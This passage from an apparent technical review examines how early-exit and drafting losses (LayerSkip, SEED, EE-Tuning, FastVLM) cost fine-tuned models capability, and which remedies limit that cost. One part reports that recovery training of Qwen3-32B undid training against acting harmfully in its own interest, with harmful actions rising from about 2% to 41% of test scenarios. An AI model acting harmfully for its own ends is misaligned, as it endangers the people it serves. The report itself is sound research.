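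To test whether the model still had the facts, researchers retrained saved copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining questions contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the new training. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use facts the model still had.

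Abilities can return in larger models too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers that Claude Opus wrote to make Qwen less likely to act harmfully in its own interest. Qwen's GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. Further training on the original Qwen's answers to generic questions raised the score to 71.2%. Generic questions teach very little advanced science, so the model had probably kept most of its knowledge.

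Part of the damage came from the model failing to finish its answers. In a version that retrained all the weights, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. A longer limit on answers didn't help. The trained model also did worse on the questions it did finish, so unfinished answers don't explain all the damage.

Recovery doesn't prove that an ability was intact all along, because the recovery data came from the original model, and imitating it may partly rebuild the old way of reasoning as well as uncover it. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such data into the training from the start, the GPQA score stayed at 71.7%, compared with 38.9% when they used Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions. Extra practice on generic questions alone therefore wasn't enough. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on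 procedurally defined tasks* (2023) revived pretrained abilities in models trained on artificial tasks by fine-tuning them back towards those tasks. That kind of retraining needs a further control, a model that never had the ability, to show how much the retraining itself teaches.

A model can also lose some facts while others remain stored but can't be recalled. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, training on new facts shifted the hidden states for all the old facts in a common direction, which made the output head favour the new answers but hardly changed the distances between those hidden states. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, then declined permanently as changes specific to individual facts accumulated. A test could therefore show severe or mild damage depending on when in training it was run.

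Elhoushi and colleagues report no recovery run for LayerSkip, and none appears to have been published for any other form of early-layer supervision. Such a run would take little compute. The model trained with the intermediate loss alone and its matched control could both be trained briefly on the same general text, using only the last-layer loss, to see whether the gap between them on GSM8K closes. The control is essential because the extra text might improve both models equally.

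The supervised layer should also be tested again after recovery training. De la Fuente and Conmy's recovery training restored GPQA scores but removed most of the behaviour they had trained in, with harmful actions rising from about 2% to 41% of test scenarios, close to the original model's rate. Recovery training could undo early supervision in the same way. If GSM8K scores recover while the early layer still predicts well, the later layers probably just needed more time to adapt. If GSM8K scores recover but the early layer's predictions get worse again, recovering the arithmetic may require undoing the supervision. If GSM8K scores don't recover, the ability may be gone or the recovery training may have been too short, and a longer run could help to show which.

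## What keeps the loss small?

Some methods train only added parts, so the training loss on early layers never changes the original weights and recovery training is unnecessary. Others let the weights change but weaken that loss or counteract its effect on existing abilities.

*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) shows how large the loss can be. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with LayerSkip at the same training budget, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters fine-tuned on one task at a time. LayerSkip used its rotating schedule, with the early exit at layer 8 of 28 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 36 in the larger.

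| Test | 1.7B, ordinary | 1.7B, LayerSkip | 4B, ordinary | 4B, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 42.2 | 75.1 | 62.2 |
| KodCode (programming) | 66.5 | 57.5 | 76.2 | 71.1 |
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 93.2 | 91.7 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| News summaries (word overlap) | 38.6 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 38.7 |

Arithmetic again suffered most and summaries least. The LayerSkip runs also used up to 10% layer dropout, so the early loss may not have caused all of the damage. On the first three tasks, each of the 30,000 steps used only one example, which gave the later layers little data to adapt with. The scores are for the task the model had just learned, so they don't measure retention.

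### Freezing the original weights

The safest remedy is to freeze the whole pretrained model and train separate exits that read its hidden states. *EE-Tuning* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each exit had its own output head, preceded in some versions by a small feed-forward network or a complete transformer layer. The exits could start as copies of parts of the original model, and they trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining data.

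The full model stays the same because nothing it computes depends on the new parts:

exit scores = new head(hidden state at layer ℓ)

full-model scores = original head(hidden state at the last layer)

Training changes only the first line, so with the exits switched off, the model is identical to the original and keeps all its abilities, including those no benchmark covers.

This guarantee holds only if each exit has its own head and the added parts stay out of the full model's computation. Training a shared head would also change the full model. In Shapiro's smaller version, the original weights were frozen but the added ones stayed in use, and the model still lost abilities.

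The guarantee doesn't cover answers from the early exits. When Pan and colleagues let the model stop early, it ran 1.2 to 1.6 times faster with comparable or better benchmark scores, and faster still if they accepted slightly worse output. An early exit could do worse on tasks outside those benchmarks.

In *SpecBound*, Wen and Feng (2026) extend the guarantee to the output by having the full model check every draft. They froze Vicuna and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained one output head per intermediate layer, which took about two hours on four H800 processors. A token can exit at any of the first ten layers if the prediction there is confident enough. Drafting stops after eight tokens, or sooner if a token reaches layer 10 without a confident prediction. The remaining layers then process the whole draft together.

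Early layers are often confident and wrong, which wastes drafts. Wen and Feng therefore divide an early layer's scores by a temperature before computing its confidence:

temperature = 1 + 0.2 × (1 − layer number / total layers)

The softmax temperature is about 1.19 at layer 2 of 32, which spreads the probabilities out and makes a premature exit less likely. It is 1 at the last layer, so the final predictions don't change. The 7B and 13B Vicuna models ran about 2.15 times faster on average, and the 7B CodeLlama ran 1.93 times faster. All of these models derive from Llama models of 2023 or earlier, and most newer models are less suited to early exit.

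Training can't adapt a frozen early layer's output to an exit, and a single linear head may be unable to extract a prediction from that output, so some exits include more layers. Balcony, a 2025 method by Jamialahmadi and colleagues, adds transformer layers at each exit and trains them to match the last layer's probabilities. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues note that adding these layers during pretraining gives better early predictions than adding them afterwards, but takes more memory and computation. Even a single linear head adds many weights. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 32,000, each separate head adds 131 million.

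### A frozen and a trained backbone compared

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *FastVLM*, compared the two approaches in models that caption images or answer questions about them. They fine-tuned the captioning models as usual, froze them, and then trained a small imitation network to approximate the last four layers' hidden states from a middle layer's. The first half of the language model, or slightly less, drafts the output using this network, and the full model checks the draft. For the other approach, they used LayerSkip.

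| Method | BLIP-2 with FlanT5, captions | BLIP-2 with OPT, captions | LLaVA-1.5 7B, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 44.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| FastVLM, frozen backbone | 43.6 | 43.4 | 27.8 |
| LayerSkip, trained backbone | 33.4 | 31.9 | 25.7 |

The caption scores are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words. Bajpai and Hanawal attribute LayerSkip's drop of more than ten points to joint training. But LayerSkip also lacks the imitation network and its training losses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Bajpai and Hanawal also trained FastVLM's own design with and without freezing, which is a closer test. They report that freezing avoided much of the damage to the full model, made the drafts only slightly worse, and reduced the number of trained weights from 146 million to 39 million.

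FastVLM's FlanT5 model scored 42.4 when the drafts came from layer 5 and 43.9 when they came from layer 21. If the check on the drafts were exact, the model would have scored 44.0 regardless of their quality. The drafts evidently affected the final captions, so freezing the weights preserves the output only if the decoding procedure is also exact.

The drafts alone were much worse than the full model's captions. Layer 12 of 24 scored 0.1 when read directly and 18.9 with the imitation network. An exit like this is useful for drafting but can't replace the full model.

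Training the early layers doesn't necessarily make generation faster than leaving the model frozen, either. In the Qwen3 comparison by Lin and colleagues, LayerSkip gave an average speedup of 1.4 times for both model sizes. EAGLE-3, which trains a separate small drafter to work from the hidden states of a frozen model, gave average speedups of 2.0 and 2.1 times. EAGLE-3 was clearly faster, although the comparison is not exact because Lin and colleagues ran it on the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

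### Limiting what the early loss can change

If the weights must change, the simplest precaution is a small supervision weight. In the looped Gemma models, low weights had little measurable cost and higher ones had more. Lin and colleagues found something similar with SEED, their own method, which drafts with the last two layers of the network instead of the first few. Whenever the full model checks a draft, it stores intermediate results for the text so far. The last two layers use these to draft the next tokens without running the 26 layers below them. Training minimises

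(last-layer loss + w × drafting loss) / (1 + w)

The table shows the 1.7B model's results on GSM8K at different weights.

| Weight w | Last layer's share of the loss | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 58.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 59.1 | 87.6 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 57.1 | 91.8 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 55.5 | 92.1 |
| 2.0 | 33% | 55.1 | 91.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave 56.3% accuracy and 37.9 tokens per second, and even the smallest drafting-loss weight more than doubled that speed. Raising the weight above 1 barely increased speed further and apparently reduced accuracy. The evidence is modest because the best and worst scores differ by only about two standard errors and each comes from a single training run. SEED's drafting loss is also not an early-exit loss, so a weight that is safe here may not be safe for an early-exit loss at layer 8.

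Rotating the supervised layers reduces the number of losses that compete at each step, but it wasn't enough to keep the capability loss small in the Qwen3 runs. There, LayerSkip rotated through the layers with a period of eight and gave the early loss the same weight as the last layer's loss, and GSM8K scores fell by 13 to 14 points.

Stopping the gradient at the exit head's input is more reliable. The exit loss then updates only the exit head, while the rest of the model still learns from the last-layer loss. If the exit has its own head and the two runs are otherwise the same, the full model ends up identical to the matched control. However, many training programs scale down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the exit head could reduce the updates to the rest of the model. Clipping the two parts separately avoids this.

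This prevents the early loss from adding to forgetting, but unlike freezing, it doesn't preserve the original model, because ordinary fine-tuning can still cause forgetting. Fine-tuning first and training the exits afterwards, as Bajpai and Hanawal did, has the same effect. They also tried training everything together for five epochs before freezing the backbone. This improved the drafts and the speed but somewhat lowered the full model's performance.

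Giving the drafter its own weights does not prevent the loss without a stopped gradient. Lin and colleagues tested a version of SEED whose drafter had separate copies of the last two layers and the output head. The full model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.1%, well below its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to poorer alignment between the drafter and the full model. But the drafter still read the full model's stored results, so the drafting loss could change the full model through them. If that was the cause, stopping the gradient at the stored results should bring accuracy back to about 56%, but Lin and colleagues don't report such a run.

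### Protecting the old abilities directly

Most measurements of the next remedies come from ordinary fine-tuning, without a training loss on early layers. They show which remedies can reduce forgetting or overfitting in general, but not how much damage from early supervision those remedies would prevent.

Replay mixes text like the pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. In models with 150 million parameters, fine-tuning without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss on that task. In Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the new material was rare in pretraining. If a share r of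 the steps goes to replay, training on the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − r) times as many steps, or a third more when r is a quarter.

These results measure performance on the new task, not retention. In the closest retention result, from de la Fuente and Conmy, mixing in the original model's own answers kept Qwen3-32B's score on hard science questions at about its original level. Such replay probably can't remove the conflict between an early loss and the last layer's loss. LayerSkip's broad training data served much the same purpose as replay, and Llama 3 8B still got worse at arithmetic. Applying the early loss only to the new data, and using the last-layer loss alone on the replayed text, might preserve more of the model's original capability.

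A penalty on changed outputs has a more direct aim. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same ordinary text, and training adds

β × Σ p₀(token) × log(p₀(token) / p(token))

where p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next token, p is the new model's, and β sets the strength. The sum is zero when the two distributions match. The early layers may then change freely as long as the final predictions on this text stay the same. The frozen copy adds roughly a third to the computation, since a forward pass costs about half as much as the backward pass that follows it in training. The unlearning method RMU protects ordinary text in a similar way, but penalises changed hidden states instead of changed outputs. Evidence that an output penalty prevents damage from an early-exit loss is still missing.

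It is also possible to penalise changes to the weights, or to average the weights after training:

averaged weights = (1 − τ) × original weights + τ × fine-tuned weights

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested both on three models they had trained to follow instructions. The table gives MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
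|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging improved the skill the models had just learned, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the models overfitting during fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, they also report a better balance between instruction following and scores on MMLU and common-sense questions, especially with τ above 0.5. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smaller gains in the table are uncertain.

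With early supervision, averaging would also undo part of what the early layers learned. In the toy model of the trade-off, training with a supervision weight of 0.3 moves the single adjustable number from 0 to 0.23. Averaging the two values equally gives 0.115, which removes three-quarters of the rise in the last-layer loss and keeps about half of the early layer's improvement. Training with a weight of 0.13 would have given the same value. In a real network, averaging and training with a lower weight may give different results, but averaging lets a developer try many values of τ after a single training run.

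### Preparing the model during pretraining

An early loss may do less damage if the early layers already predict well. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues studied one way to achieve this, pretraining with layer dropout and no early-exit loss, in more than 2,400 training runs on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The best results came from a dropout rate that rises across the layers, from first to last, and falls during training, reaching zero by the end. The table gives perplexities calculated from their reported losses.

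| Parameters | Highest dropout rate | Full model | Stopped three-quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 6.35 | 51.6 |
| 1.8 billion | 60% | 6.27 | 10.3 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 5.65 | 46.2 |
| 3.9 billion | 80% | 5.73 | 8.5 |
| 8.2 billion | 99% | 5.27 | 5.9 |

The early predictions improved greatly, while the full model's perplexity changed by about 1%. Skipping layers also saved 15% to 25% of the training computation. The 8.2-billion run had no matching run without dropout, so we can't tell whether its high dropout rate harmed the full model.

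Benchmark results are slightly less favourable. With dropout, the 1.8-billion model scored up to 1.4 points lower on nine of eleven tests and the same on the other two, although its perplexity had improved. The 3.9-billion model improved on seven tests and declined on four. The eleven tests don't cover school maths, as GSM8K does, or free-form factual recall, as TriviaQA does, where much of the loss from LayerSkip occurred.

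Pretraining with dropout still helped when exit layers were trained afterwards. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues froze models of 270 to 906 million parameters and added Balcony's exit layers. Models pretrained with dropout had lower early-exit losses than those without it, and higher dropout rates lowered the losses further. It remains untested whether pretraining with dropout would also reduce capability loss when all of a model's weights are fine-tuned with an early-exit loss.

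Lin and colleagues tried SEED without changing pretraining, on the 1.7B Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned for GSM8K. After a second round of training, accuracy went from 56.3% to 56.5% and the model generated text 2.4 times faster. This was a single run, tested only on the task the model was trained for. By the unpaired formula, a true loss of up to three points is still plausible. They also ran no control with a second round of ordinary training, which might have raised the score further.

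| Remedy | What is guaranteed | What is only measured | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with separate exits | The full model is identical to the original | Quality and speed of early answers | Extra weights at each exit, weaker early predictions |
| Frozen model with an exact check of every draft | The output is identical to the original's | Speedups of about 1.9 to 2.2 times in SpecBound | Extra heads, and a full-depth check of every draft |
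| Stopped gradient with a separate head | The full model matches the control, if clipping is separate | Quality of early predictions | Early layers don't adapt, and ordinary forgetting remains |
| Small supervision weight | Nothing | Best GSM8K score at a weight of 0.5 in SEED | Slightly slower drafting |
| Rotating schedule | Nothing | Losses of 13 to 14 points on GSM8K despite its use in Qwen3 | Less frequent training of each exit |
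| Replay | Nothing | Better results on the new task | More training steps and suitable text |
| Output penalty | Nothing | No figures for early supervision | About a third more computation |
| Weight averaging | Nothing | Gains of 0.07 to 0.24 on MT-Bench over the penalty alone | Part of what the early layers learned |
| Layer dropout in pretraining | Nothing | Much better early exits, about 1% change in full-model perplexity | Only possible before or during pretraining |
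| SEED on a tuned model | Nothing about the full model's accuracy | GSM8K from 56.3% to 56.5% in one run | A second round of fine-tuning |
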